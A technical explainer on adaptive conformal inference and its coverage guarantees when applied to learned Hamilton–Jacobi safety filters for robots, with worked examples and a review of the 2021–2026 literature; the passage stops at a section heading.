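# Adaptive conformal inference for learned safety predictions, and what its coverage guarantees promise

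## Background: conformal prediction and learned safety values

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) is a statistical method for putting error bars on a stream of predictions when the source of the data may change. After each prediction, the algorithm compares the error bars with the true outcome, then widens or narrows the next ones. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), using stock-market volatility as an example. Roboticists have since applied it to learned safety predictors, which are neural networks that score how close a machine is to a failure such as a collision. The scores can be wrong, especially in situations that the training data barely covered. Engineers therefore want a safety margin on each score and some reason to believe that the margin is the right size.

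This work takes its error bars from conformal prediction, which statisticians developed from the late 1990s, and its safety scores from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory.

### Split conformal prediction

Take any trained model $\hat f$ that predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, needs a calibration set as well: $n$ examples with known outcomes that played no part in training. Each example gets a conformity score, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is the absolute error $|y - \hat f(x)|$. The user picks a target rate $\alpha$, the share of misses they will accept, sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest, where

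$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil .$$

If $q$ is that score, the prediction set for a new input contains every value whose score is at most $q$. For absolute errors, this set is the interval $\hat f(x) \pm q$.

Suppose a model predicts how far from a shelf a robot will stop, and an engineer has tried it on 19 fresh runs. The sorted absolute errors are 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 13 cm, then 15, 17, 20, 24, 31 and 58 cm. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the rule gives $k = \lceil 0.9 \times 20 \rceil = 18$, so $q$ is 31 cm. If the model predicts 120 cm for the next run, the interval is 89 to 151 cm.

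That interval holds the true distance 90% of the time if the order of the runs carries no information. The next run's error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20 when ranked with the 19 calibration scores. The interval misses only when the new error exceeds the 18th smallest calibration score, which puts it at rank 19 or 20, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 20. By the same counting, coverage is exactly $k/(n+1)$ for any $n$, as long as no scores tie and $k$ is at most $n$. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this value lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise the coverage.

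The $n+1$ in the formula accounts for the new score. With 19 scores it changes nothing, because the plain 90% quantile is also the 18th score. With 20 scores the plain quantile is still the 18th, and coverage would be 18/21, about 86%. The corrected rule takes the 19th score and gets 19/21, a little over 90%. With eight scores or fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the method returns an infinite interval, because so few scores cannot support a 90% claim for a finite one.

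The coverage guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the data would not change its joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this assumption, as do names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though those draws are not independent. Because the assumption concerns only the data, even a very inaccurate model gets 90% coverage, with intervals wide enough to make up for its errors.

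The score can also be chosen freely, and the choice determines how useful the intervals are. Someone concerned only about overestimates can score each example by the prediction minus the outcome. This gives a one-sided bound, in which the true value is at least the prediction minus $q$. In safety work, this one-sided $q$ is the margin subtracted from a predicted safety value to get a cautious lower bound.

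### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets and over inputs. Both averages can hide a good deal.

If the engineer had drawn a different 19 runs, $q$ would have been different, and so would the coverage on all later runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent data without ties, the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and $\alpha(n+1)$, which are 18 and 2 in the example. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is about 0.066. By this formula, about 42% of such calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and about 8% give less than 80%. With 999 scores instead of 19, the standard deviation falls below one percentage point.

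The coverage guarantee is an average over inputs, and more data does not change that. If nine tenths of the inputs are easy and the interval covers 98% of them, but only 18% of the hard tenth, the average coverage is $0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.9$, exactly as promised. The hard tenth could be the moments when the robot is right beside the shelf, and the theorem would still hold.

If the inputs fall into a few known groups, computing a separate $q$ for each group restores the coverage guarantee within each one. For inputs that vary continuously, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees coverage of $1-\alpha$ at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must return intervals of infinite expected length. Guaranteeing coverage in each situation therefore requires further assumptions about the data.

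### Safety values

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from a failure function $l(s)$, which is negative exactly on the states $s$ that count as failures. For collision avoidance, $l$ can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a state is then the worst margin the system will ever meet if the best possible controller takes over now:

$$V(s) = \sup_{\pi} \inf_{t \ge 0} l(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

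where $\pi$ ranges over all control policies and $s_t$ is the state that the policy reaches after $t$ steps.

A cart rolling towards a wall shows how $V$ differs from $l$. Let $l$ be the distance to the wall in metres, negative once the cart has gone through it. Each second, the driver can slow the cart by 1 m/s, and it then travels at the new speed. From 3 m/s it needs $2 + 1 = 3$ metres to stop. At this speed, $V = 5 - 3 = 2$ when the cart is five metres from the wall. At two metres, $V = 2 - 3 = -1$, even though $l$ is still $+2$ and the cart has not reached the wall. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot in a state with negative $V$ as "doomed" to fail whatever it does.

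The value also obeys a one-step equation, where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under action $a$:

$$V(s) = \min\{\, l(s),\ \max_a V(s') \,\}.$$

The worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst one still to come. Classical solvers apply this equation over a grid of states, and the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at six. (Their survey flips the signs, so that positive values mean danger. Papers differ on this.)

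### The discounted target

For systems with more than six variables, the field turned to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from recorded transitions. The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the safety value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as safely as possible afterwards, so that $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$. However, the one-step equation has false solutions as well as the correct one. If $c$ is any constant below every value of $l$, setting $V(s) = c$ everywhere satisfies the equation, because the minimum is always $c$, but it labels every state unsafe. The update is therefore not a contraction, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for discounting.

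Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, supplied the fix that most later work uses. For a transition from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the network trains towards the target

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\, l(s_t) + \gamma \min\{\, l(s_t),\ \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) \,\},$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared gap between $Q(s_t,a_t)$ and $R_t$. If two candidate value functions differ by at most $D$, one such update leaves them at most $\gamma D$ apart, so repeated updates close in on a single answer. The target contains the network's own estimate at the next state, and so it is no measurement of what eventually happened to the machine.

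Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it stops at once and only the present margin counts. Discounting therefore raises the value of a state that has not failed yet but inevitably will. For the cart at 2 metres and 3 m/s, the true value is $-1$, and working backwards from the crash gives a discounted value of $2(1-\gamma) - \gamma^2$. This is about $-0.96$ for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $-0.61$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.7$ it is $+0.11$, so a cart that cannot stop in time counts as safe.

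In a deterministic system, the error is always upward, because the present margin $l(s)$ is never below $V(s)$ and mixing it in can only raise the result. Hsu and colleagues claim a conservative guarantee for their own discounted equation, which also includes reaching a goal, but point out that the safety-only version has none. In practice, designers set $\gamma$ close to 1, so the bias is small for failures a few steps away and larger for distant ones.

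*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the bias by multiplying each future margin by a positive discount factor that shrinks with time, which cannot change the margin's sign. It also proves that the matching update is still a contraction. Over an unlimited horizon, however, the factor shrinks towards zero, and the value of every safe state shrinks with it. The value's sign separates doomed states from safe ones, but its size no longer indicates how safe a safe state is. A filter that subtracts a margin from the value needs that information, and the learned filters that follow use the 2019 target.

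### The filter and its fixed threshold

A safety filter sits between two controllers. The task policy pursues the goal and may know nothing of safety. The backup policy always takes the action with the highest $Q$. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, write the standard switching rule with a fixed threshold $\varepsilon > 0$:

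$$\text{use the task policy's action } a \text{ if } Q(s,a) \ge \varepsilon, \text{ otherwise use the backup policy.}$$

With an exact, undiscounted $Q$, this rule would keep the value at or above $\varepsilon$ from any state where it is already that high. At least one action from such a state keeps the value at or above $\varepsilon$, and the rule allows a task action only if it does the same.

A learned $Q$ removes that assurance, so the threshold has to be large enough to cover the error. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) likewise lets the user choose any threshold from zero upwards, and Huriot and colleagues complain that earlier work offers no formal guidance on choosing it. No single threshold can suit every state, because the errors are larger where training data were sparse. A threshold of half a metre is too small where the network overestimates by a metre, and it stops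 the cart needlessly where the network is accurate. The backup policy follows the same $Q$, so it repeats the network's mistakes about which action is safest.

A latent world model lets the same method work from camera images instead of a list of positions and speeds. The model has an encoder, which compresses each image into a vector called the latent state, and a transition model, which predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier on images labelled as safe or failed and used its output as $l$. They then learned the safety value on transitions generated by the world model, so the robot did not have to fail repeatedly during learning. For a simulated car, they trained the world model on 2,000 recorded trajectories and limited each generated run to 25 steps so that it would not drift far from real data. On a real robot arm, the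 failure was spilling sweets from an open bag, which is hard to define with a formula. Their filter cut failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to a walking robot, combining colour images with readings from the robot's own body. The safety assurance is limited by the training data, however. The robot avoids failure as best it can "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it. If the encoder maps a safe scene and a dangerous one to the same vector, the filter must treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) aims to measure this limit.

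### Why the two do not simply combine

The engineer's method for calibrating stopping distances can be applied to such a filter, but its guarantee does not carry over. Applying it would mean recording some steps, scoring each one by how far $Q$ overestimated, taking the right quantile of those scores, and subtracting it from every later prediction.

The states in a single run are not exchangeable, because a cart approaching a wall must pass 5 metres before 3, and 3 before 2. Huriot and colleagues say the same of trajectories in general. The errors are also correlated. Glare that causes an encoder error at one step is usually still there at the next, so twenty consecutive scores may carry little more information than one. If the overestimates grow as the cart nears the wall, the newest score will tend to be the largest so far, and the ranks will not be equally likely. Treating each whole run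 as one data point avoids these problems, provided the runs are independent and the engineer can collect enough of them.

Even then, switching the filter on disturbs its calibration. Suppose the engineer collects scores while the task policy drives alone, then switches the filter on with its new margin. The backup policy now steps in earlier, so the cart spends its time in different states and the old scores no longer represent how it drives. New scores from these states would give a different margin, which would change the driving again.

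Changed dynamics do the most damage. If the cart's brakes wear until they slow it by only 0.5 m/s each second, stopping from 3 m/s takes $2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5$ metres. Five metres from the wall, the true value has then fallen from $+2$ to $-2.5$, but a network trained on good brakes still outputs about $+2$. If its calibration errors were a few centimetres, its margin $q$ is also a few centimetres, and because split conformal prediction computes $q$ only once, repeated misses would not widen it. A change of hardware can have the same effect. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) note that the same action can be safe for one robot and unsafe for another, because arms with different links and joints sweep through different space to reach the same hand position.

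*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) weakens the theorem to allow for some of this. It replaces the coverage bound $1-\alpha$ with $1-\alpha-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a slack term for the departure from exchangeability. The weaker bound is useful when $\eta$ is small. For the cart with worn brakes, which would produce a miss on nearly every fast approach, $\eta$ would have to be almost as large as $1-\alpha$, and the bound would be close to zero. Gibbs and Candès dropped the assumption of exchangeability altogether and used each observed miss to adjust the level at which the algorithm picks its next quantile.

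## 2021: the adaptive update and its long-run guarantee

Gibbs and Candès compared their method with two earlier ways of handling distribution shift, both of which require some knowledge of the shift in advance. Tibshirani and colleagues weighted each calibration example by how much more common its kind of input had become. This requires an accurate estimate of the change and works only if the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Cauchois and colleagues chose a single cautious level that is valid for every shift up to a stated size. Both approaches handle a single change in distribution. Gibbs and Candès instead considered a stream of predictions, where each outcome arrives soon after its prediction and shows whether the prediction set contained it.

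### The update rule

At round $t$ the algorithm has a score function $S_t$ and a quantile function $\hat Q_t$, which it computes from past scores. For the new input $X_t$ it issues the set

$$C_t = \{\, y : S_t(X_t, y) \le q_t \,\}, \qquad q_t = \hat Q_t(1-\alpha_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the working level, usually started at the target rate $\alpha$. Then the true outcome arrives. The algorithm records $\text{err}_t = 1$ if the set missed it and $\text{err}_t = 0$ if the set covered it, and computes the next level with a step size $\lambda$:

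$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

When the set covers the outcome, the update raises the level by $\lambda\alpha$, which makes the next set slightly smaller. After a miss, it lowers the level by $\lambda(1-\alpha)$, which makes the next set larger. At $\alpha = 0.1$, one miss cancels nine covered rounds, so the level can stay near a fixed value only if about one round in ten is a miss.

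We can apply the rule to the robot from the stopping-distance example, whose four largest calibration errors, out of 19, were 20, 24, 31 and 58 cm. Suppose the engineer uses only those 19 errors for calibration and sets $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Gibbs and Candès use the plain quantile, without the $n+1$ correction. The 0.9 quantile is again the 18th smallest error, 31 cm.

| Round | Working level $\alpha_t$ | Quantile $1-\alpha_t$ | $q_t$ | Actual error | Result |
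|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 31 cm | 6 cm | cover |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.895 | 31 cm | 11 cm | cover |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.890 | 24 cm | 4 cm | cover |
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.885 | 24 cm | 40 cm | miss |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.930 | 31 cm | 50 cm | miss |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 58 cm | 70 cm | miss |
| 7 | −0.020 | 1.020 | infinite | any | cover |

Three covers raise the level from 0.100 to 0.115. Then a brake begins to slip, and three misses lower the level to −0.020. This corresponds to a 102% quantile, which no data set has, so by convention the algorithm returns an infinite interval, which contains every possible distance. After four such intervals the level is back at zero and $q_t$ is 58 cm again. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the same six outcomes would have left the level at 0.088 and the interval at 31 cm, so the robot's intervals would have kept missing for much longer.

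Changing the level works because the old scores usually still contain a suitable quantile. After a moderate shift, the 90% quantile of the old scores might miss 30% of the time, while the 98% quantile misses 10% of the time. The right level for a 10% miss rate is then 0.02. Gibbs and Candès write $\alpha_t^*$ for this level, which changes over time. If the new errors are larger than every old score, no finite quantile of those scores is large enough, so in their experiments they also recomputed the scores and the quantile function from recent data. For the robot, the errors of 40, 50 and 70 cm would join the calibration set and widen later intervals directly.

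The update depends only on whether a miss occurred, not on its size. With $q_t$ at 31 cm, an error of 32 cm and an error of 3 metres lower the level by the same amount. Gibbs and Candès point out that the update is a gradient descent step on the pinball loss, the standard loss for estimating quantiles, whose slope depends only on which side of the target the estimate lies. They also tried replacing $\text{err}_t$ with an average of its values so far, weighted towards recent rounds. The level moved more smoothly, but the results were almost identical.

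### Why the working level stays in bounds

The coverage guarantee depends on a short lemma. It assumes that $\alpha_1$ lies between 0 and 1, that $\hat Q_t(x) = \infty$ for every $x$ above 1, and that $\hat Q_t(x) = -\infty$ for every $x$ below 0. The lemma then states that

$$-\lambda \le \alpha_t \le 1+\lambda \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Gibbs and Candès prove this by contradiction, but a direct argument is easier to follow. Suppose the level drops below 0. One round earlier it was at 0 or above, and a single miss lowers it by $\lambda(1-\alpha)$, so it is now no lower than $-\lambda(1-\alpha)$. At a negative level, the algorithm looks up a quantile above 1, which is infinite, and issues a set that contains every outcome. A miss is therefore impossible while the level is negative, so the level rises by $\lambda\alpha$ each round until it is back at 0 or above.

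A similar argument bounds the level from above. When the level is above 1, the algorithm looks up a quantile below 0, which is $-\infty$. No outcome has a score that low, so the set is empty, the round is a certain miss, and the level falls. The level can therefore pass 1 only by rising $\lambda\alpha$ from 1 or below, so it is at most $1+\lambda\alpha$.

This argument proves slightly more than the lemma, since the level always stays between $-\lambda(1-\alpha)$ and $1+\lambda\alpha$. It also assumes nothing about the outcomes. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) restates the proof for any single sequence of data, without assuming exchangeability, stationarity or any distribution. Principato and Stoltz (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, treat the method as a game against an opponent who may choose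 each outcome maliciously after seeing all earlier rounds, but who still cannot cause a miss when the prediction set contains every possible outcome.

The proof does need the infinite and empty sets. An engineer might prefer to cap the robot's interval at 58 cm, because an infinite one is useless for planning. But if every later error is 70 cm, the capped interval misses every round, the level falls without limit, and there is no coverage guarantee. For a one-sided safety bound, the infinite set amounts to an infinite margin, which makes every action look unsafe, and the empty set amounts to a margin of minus infinity, which makes every action look safe.

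A common variant updates the threshold directly instead of the level, with $q_{t+1} = q_t + \lambda(\text{err}_t - \alpha)$. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a matching lemma for it, but they have to assume that every score lies between 0 and some known bound $B$, because misses become impossible only once the threshold exceeds the largest possible score. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) explains that the original rule doesn't need this assumption because it in effect converts scores of any size into bounded ones. The level only has to cross the range from 0 to 1, however large the errors grow.

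### The long-run bound

Adding up the updates from round 1 to round $T$ gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

and rearranging gives an exact expression for the gap between the observed miss rate and the target:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}.$$

By the lemma, $\alpha_{T+1}$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$, so it is at most $\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda$ away from $\alpha_1$. Therefore

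$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha \right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

This is the central result of the 2021 paper. The right-hand side shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, so the long-run share of misses converges to $\alpha$ for any data sequence. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) extends the result to step sizes that shrink over time.

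With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, the bound is 0.181 after 1,000 rounds and 0.018 after 10,000. The miss rate after 1,000 rounds can't reach the 28% that the first figure seems to allow, because the bound covers errors in both directions and most of it comes from the harmless one, too few misses. Misses can exceed the target only if the level ends lower than it began, and a level that starts at 0.1 can fall by at most 0.105. The exact expression then allows at most $0.105/0.005 = 21$ misses beyond the target, or 121 in the first 1,000 rounds. The level can rise by as much as 0.905, so there could also be no misses at all in those rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the total number of misses must be between 819 and 1,021.

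A larger step size tightens the bound. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the bound is 0.019 after only 1,000 rounds. But the level also jumps by 0.045 at every miss, so the intervals change width abruptly even when the environment has not changed.

Gibbs and Candès also asked whether mild assumptions on the shift would improve the bound, and concluded that they would only if the starting level was good. They considered an environment with one fixed right level $\alpha^*$, where the miss probability rises linearly with the level on both sides of $\alpha^*$. Ignoring random noise, the level converges geometrically to $\alpha^*$. Over a long run, the number of misses differs from the target by $|\alpha_1 - \alpha^*|/\lambda$. If the right level is 0.02 and the algorithm starts at 0.1 with $\lambda = 0.005$, it makes 16 extra misses on the way. The user does not know $\alpha^*$ in advance, so the general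 bound has to allow for the worst case.

### Shorter windows

A robot operator will care about the next minute as well as the next 10,000 rounds. The same lemma gives a bound for any window. If the window starts at round $r$ and lasts $W$ rounds, summing the updates inside it gives

$$\sum_{t=r}^{r+W-1} \text{err}_t = \alpha W + \frac{\alpha_r - \alpha_{r+W}}{\lambda} \le \alpha W + \frac{1+2\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

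The last term is the number of misses the window can contain beyond its target number. It is 22 at $\lambda = 0.05$ and 202 at $\lambda = 0.005$, or 21 and 201 with the narrower range in the proof above. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the bound therefore allows 212 misses in a window of 100 rounds, which is more than the window can contain, so it rules out nothing. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) uses a similar subtraction to derive window bounds for forecasts several steps ahead, and warns that they may be uninformative for windows of fixed length.

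The number of consecutive misses needed to push the level below zero and force an infinite set depends on the level before the first miss. Starting from 0.1 with $\lambda = 0.005$, it takes 23 misses, so a controller that makes ten decisions a second would be wrong for 2.3 seconds. With $\lambda = 0.05$, it takes three misses.

A long quiet period can make the next failure worse. Suppose the robot keeps its 19 old calibration errors but moves to a smooth floor, where its errors are always below 1 cm. The interval covers the error in every round, so the level rises by 0.0005 each time and reaches 1 after 1,800 rounds. By then the interval has shrunk to about 1 cm. If the brakes now fail and the errors jump to 40 cm, the level has to fall most of the way back before the interval is wide enough, which takes more than 200 misses in a row. The miss rate over the whole run is still close to 10%,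 because these misses offset the earlier rounds that had none.

Recomputing the quantile from recent scores largely prevents this. On the smooth floor, the calibration set would fill with small errors, the 90% quantile would shrink to match them, and misses would continue at about the usual rate, so the level would stay near 0.1. But this protection comes from the choice of calibration data, and the lemma does not depend on that choice.

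### When the environment changes slowly

To prove more about individual rounds, Gibbs and Candès had to make assumptions about the data. They assumed that the environment is in one of a set of hidden states, such as calm or turbulent markets, and moves between them as a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. Given the sequence of states, the data points are independent, and each state has its own data distribution. They also assumed that the score and quantile functions stay fixed and that the algorithm has run long enough for the working level and hidden state to reach a joint stationary distribution.

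Each state $a$ has a right level $\alpha_a^*$, at which the set would miss with probability exactly $\alpha$. The size of the distribution shift is the average distance the right level moves in one round, $\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,|\alpha^*_{A_{t+1}} - \alpha^*_{A_t}|$, where $A_t$ is the state at round $t$. If the right level drifts steadily from 0.10 to 0.05 over 50 rounds, it moves by 0.001 a round.

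Theorem 4.1 bounds the chance that the observed miss rate over $T$ rounds is off by $d$ or more:

$$\Pr\left( \left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha \right| \ge d \right) \le 2e^{-Td^2/8} + 2\exp\left( -\frac{T g\, d^2}{8(2-g)\sigma_B^2 + 20Bd} \right).$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute difference between $\alpha$ and the average miss rate in any state, and $\sigma_B^2$ is the mean square of that difference. The chain's spectral gap, $g$, is larger when the influence of the environment's past state fades faster.

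The two terms correspond to two ways in which misses depend on one another. A miss lowers the level and makes the next miss less likely, so for a given sequence of states, misses spread out at least as evenly as independent coin flips. The first term comes from applying a standard inequality to such flips. The second term accounts for misses that can cluster when the environment stays for a long time in a state where the sets are too small. Gibbs and Candès show that $B$ is at most a constant times $\lambda$ plus the shift divided by $\lambda$, with the shift measured in its worst case over states, so the clustering is mild when the environment changes slowly.

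This theorem is often weaker than the assumption-free bound. With $T = 10{,}000$ and a negligible second term, the theorem's Markov bound puts the chance of a gap of 0.05 or more at no more than 9%, whereas at $\lambda = 0.005$ the assumption-free bound rules out any gap above 0.018. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that the assumption-free bound shrinks faster as $T$ grows. But it loosens as $\lambda$ gets smaller, and a small $\lambda$ is the sensible choice for a nearly stable environment. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, the assumption-free bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.9, which is useless, while the Markov bound is still 9%.

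Theorem 4.2 concerns a single round. Let $M(\alpha_t \mid A_t)$ be the probability of a miss at the current level in the current state, and let $L$ limit how steeply that probability changes with the level. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ (M(\alpha_t \mid A_t) - \alpha)^2 \big] \le \frac{L(1+\lambda)}{\lambda}\,\Delta + \frac{L\lambda}{2}.$$

The proof tracks the squared distance between the working level and the right level. On average, each update reduces this distance by at least $2\lambda/L$ times the squared gap in miss probability. Random misses add at most $\lambda^2$ a round to the distance, and movement of the right level adds at most $2(1+\lambda)\Delta$ on average, where the factor $1+\lambda$ comes from the lemma. Over a long run, the reductions cannot exceed the increases, so dividing by $2\lambda/L$ gives the bound.

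In the ideal case, where the quantile function is exactly right for every state, $L = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the theorem then gives the values below, and the last column is the square root of the bound.

| Average shift per round, $\Delta$ | Bound on the mean squared gap | Typical gap from $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 5 points |
| 0.00001 | 0.0045 | 7 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.0226 | 15 points |
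| 0.001 | 0.2035 | 45 points |

Even with no shift, the bound allows a typical miss probability of 5% or 15% instead of 10%, because the level keeps moving. At a shift of $\Delta = 0.001$ per round, the bound is almost uninformative. The step size that minimizes the bound is $\lambda = \sqrt{2\Delta}$, or about 0.045 in this case, which reduces the typical gap it allows to 21 percentage points. Faster shifts therefore need larger steps, but the user rarely knows $\Delta$. Gibbs and Candès (2022) later tuned the step size automatically in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*.

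Like the guarantee of split conformal prediction, the theorem holds on average, in this case over states. A state that occurs 1% of the time could have a miss probability of 60% and add only $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$ to the mean squared gap.

Gibbs and Candès did not expect the model's assumptions to hold exactly in any real setting, but offered the results as representative of how the algorithm behaves. In their 2022 paper they called the fixed score and quantile functions "clearly problematic", because a user should update both under distribution shift. Their 2021 experiments updated both, so neither theorem strictly applies to those experiments.

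### Stock volatility and election night

In their first experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted how sharply a stock's price would move from one day to the next. They took daily opening prices published by *The Wall Street Journal* and defined each day's volatility as the square of its percentage return. They predicted volatility with GARCH(1,1), a standard model in which large price moves tend to follow large price moves, and refitted it every day on the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. The conformity score was the error divided by the predicted volatility, and they computed the quantile from the last 1,250 scores. They set $\alpha = 0.1$ and chose $\lambda = 0.005$ because the level then moved fairly steadily and still responded to shifts.

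They compared this with the same procedure at a fixed level of 0.1, measuring coverage in moving windows of 500 trading days. For comparison, they also simulated a sequence of independent misses with probability 0.1. Coverage over 500 days of such a sequence has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so some variation around 90% is unavoidable.

The main text shows four of the 12 stocks and indices examined, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them. Its coverage strayed far from 90% for long periods, and for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, it broke down during the 2008 financial crisis. The coverage of adaptive conformal inference stayed within the range of the simulated sequence on those four, and the method performed well on all 12.

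These results are much better than the coverage guarantee requires. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the window bound allows 252 misses in 500 days, or about 50% coverage. The method did better because the scores were well behaved, as Gibbs and Candès showed by rerunning the experiment with the plain error as the score, without dividing by the predicted volatility. The algorithm, step size and long-run bound were the same, but coverage in the 500-day windows varied much more widely around 90%.

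Errors in predicting volatility grow with volatility itself. In a crisis, nearly every unscaled error ranks among the largest of the past five years, and in the calm that follows, nearly every one ranks low. The right level therefore moves a long way, and small steps cannot keep up with it. Dividing the errors by the predicted volatility removes most of this movement before the algorithm adjusts the level. A larger $\lambda$ helped only partly. An engineer who can estimate where a learned safety predictor is least accurate should therefore put that estimate into the score, so that the working level needs to move less.

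The second experiment replayed the night of the 2020 US presidential election. *The Washington Post* had used conformal prediction to estimate vote totals in counties that were still counting, and Gibbs and Candès rebuilt the core of its method using data for 3,111 counties. A quantile regression used each county's ethnic make-up, ages, sex ratio, income and education to predict a lower and an upper limit for the change in its Democratic vote since 2016. The conformity score was the distance from the actual change to the nearer limit, positive if the change fell outside the limits and negative if it fell inside.

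Eastern counties report their vote counts before western ones, and small rural counties before large urban ones, so counties lack the exchangeability that ordinary conformal prediction relies on. To imitate the east-to-west pattern, Gibbs and Candès sorted the counties by time zone, from the east coast to Hawaii, and shuffled them within each zone. They began predicting once 500 counties had reported. Before each new prediction, they randomly split the counties reported so far, using three quarters to fit the regression and the rest for calibration.

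Measured over windows of 300 counties, coverage at the fixed level fell sharply whenever the count crossed into a new time zone. The adaptive method stayed near 90% throughout, varying no more than it would if misses were independent. With about 2,600 predictions, the long-run bound alone guarantees only that the overall miss rate is within seven percentage points of the target. The evidence is limited because the experimenters constructed the ordering that produced the shift, and the paper tests only these two domains. Gibbs and Candès called for tests on a wider variety of shifts.

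In 2022, Bastani and colleagues raised the further objection that a level can also produce the right average by swinging between too high and too low.

### The outcome has to arrive every round

In both experiments, the true answer always arrived before the next prediction, which is often not the case for robots. The update needs $\text{err}_t$ at every round, and the long-run bound applies only to the errors that the algorithm records. If half of all misses go unnoticed and the algorithm counts them as covered, the recorded error rate will still settle at 10%, but the true rate will settle at 20%. Gibbs and Candès stated that their methods were specific to settings where each outcome is revealed in turn, and listed delayed outcomes as an open problem.

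El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what a fixed delay costs. Suppose each prediction concerns an outcome $\tau$ rounds ahead. The natural update is then

$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With $\tau = 5$, the level for round 6 depends on the result of round 1, the level for round 11 on the result of round 6, and so on, while rounds 2, 7 and 12 form a separate chain. The algorithm is in effect running five copies of the ordinary method, each of which sees one round in five. The lemma holds for every copy, and El Halabi and Brandt add the copies together to get a long-run bound. If all the copies start at the same level, this bound is $\tau$ times the ordinary one, so the miss rate still converges to the target, but the bound takes $\tau$ times as long to reach a given value. For example, with a starting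 level of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.005$, a delay of ten rounds gives a bound of 0.181 after 10,000 rounds, which the ordinary method reaches after 1,000.

Delay affects the single-round result differently. El Halabi and Brandt extend Theorem 4.2 and find that the shift term now measures how far the right level moves over $\tau$ rounds instead of one. A delay that is harmless when the environment changes over hours is therefore serious when it changes within a few rounds. They propose dividing the delay by the time over which past errors stay informative. In simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when each error resembled the one before it, but less well when only the size of the errors persisted, as in stock volatility, or when the environment jumped between regimes.

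For a safety value, the delay can be as long as the run, because the worst margin still to come can't be known until the run ends.

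## 2022 to 2024: step sizes, shorter windows and uninformative coverage

Users of the 2021 method must guess the step size $\lambda$, because the best value depends on how fast the environment will change. The method's long-run guarantee is also weak enough that a rule that ignores the data can meet it. Between 2022 and 2024, statisticians addressed both weaknesses with tools from online learning, the study of algorithms that must act before each outcome arrives.

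### What a wrong step size costs

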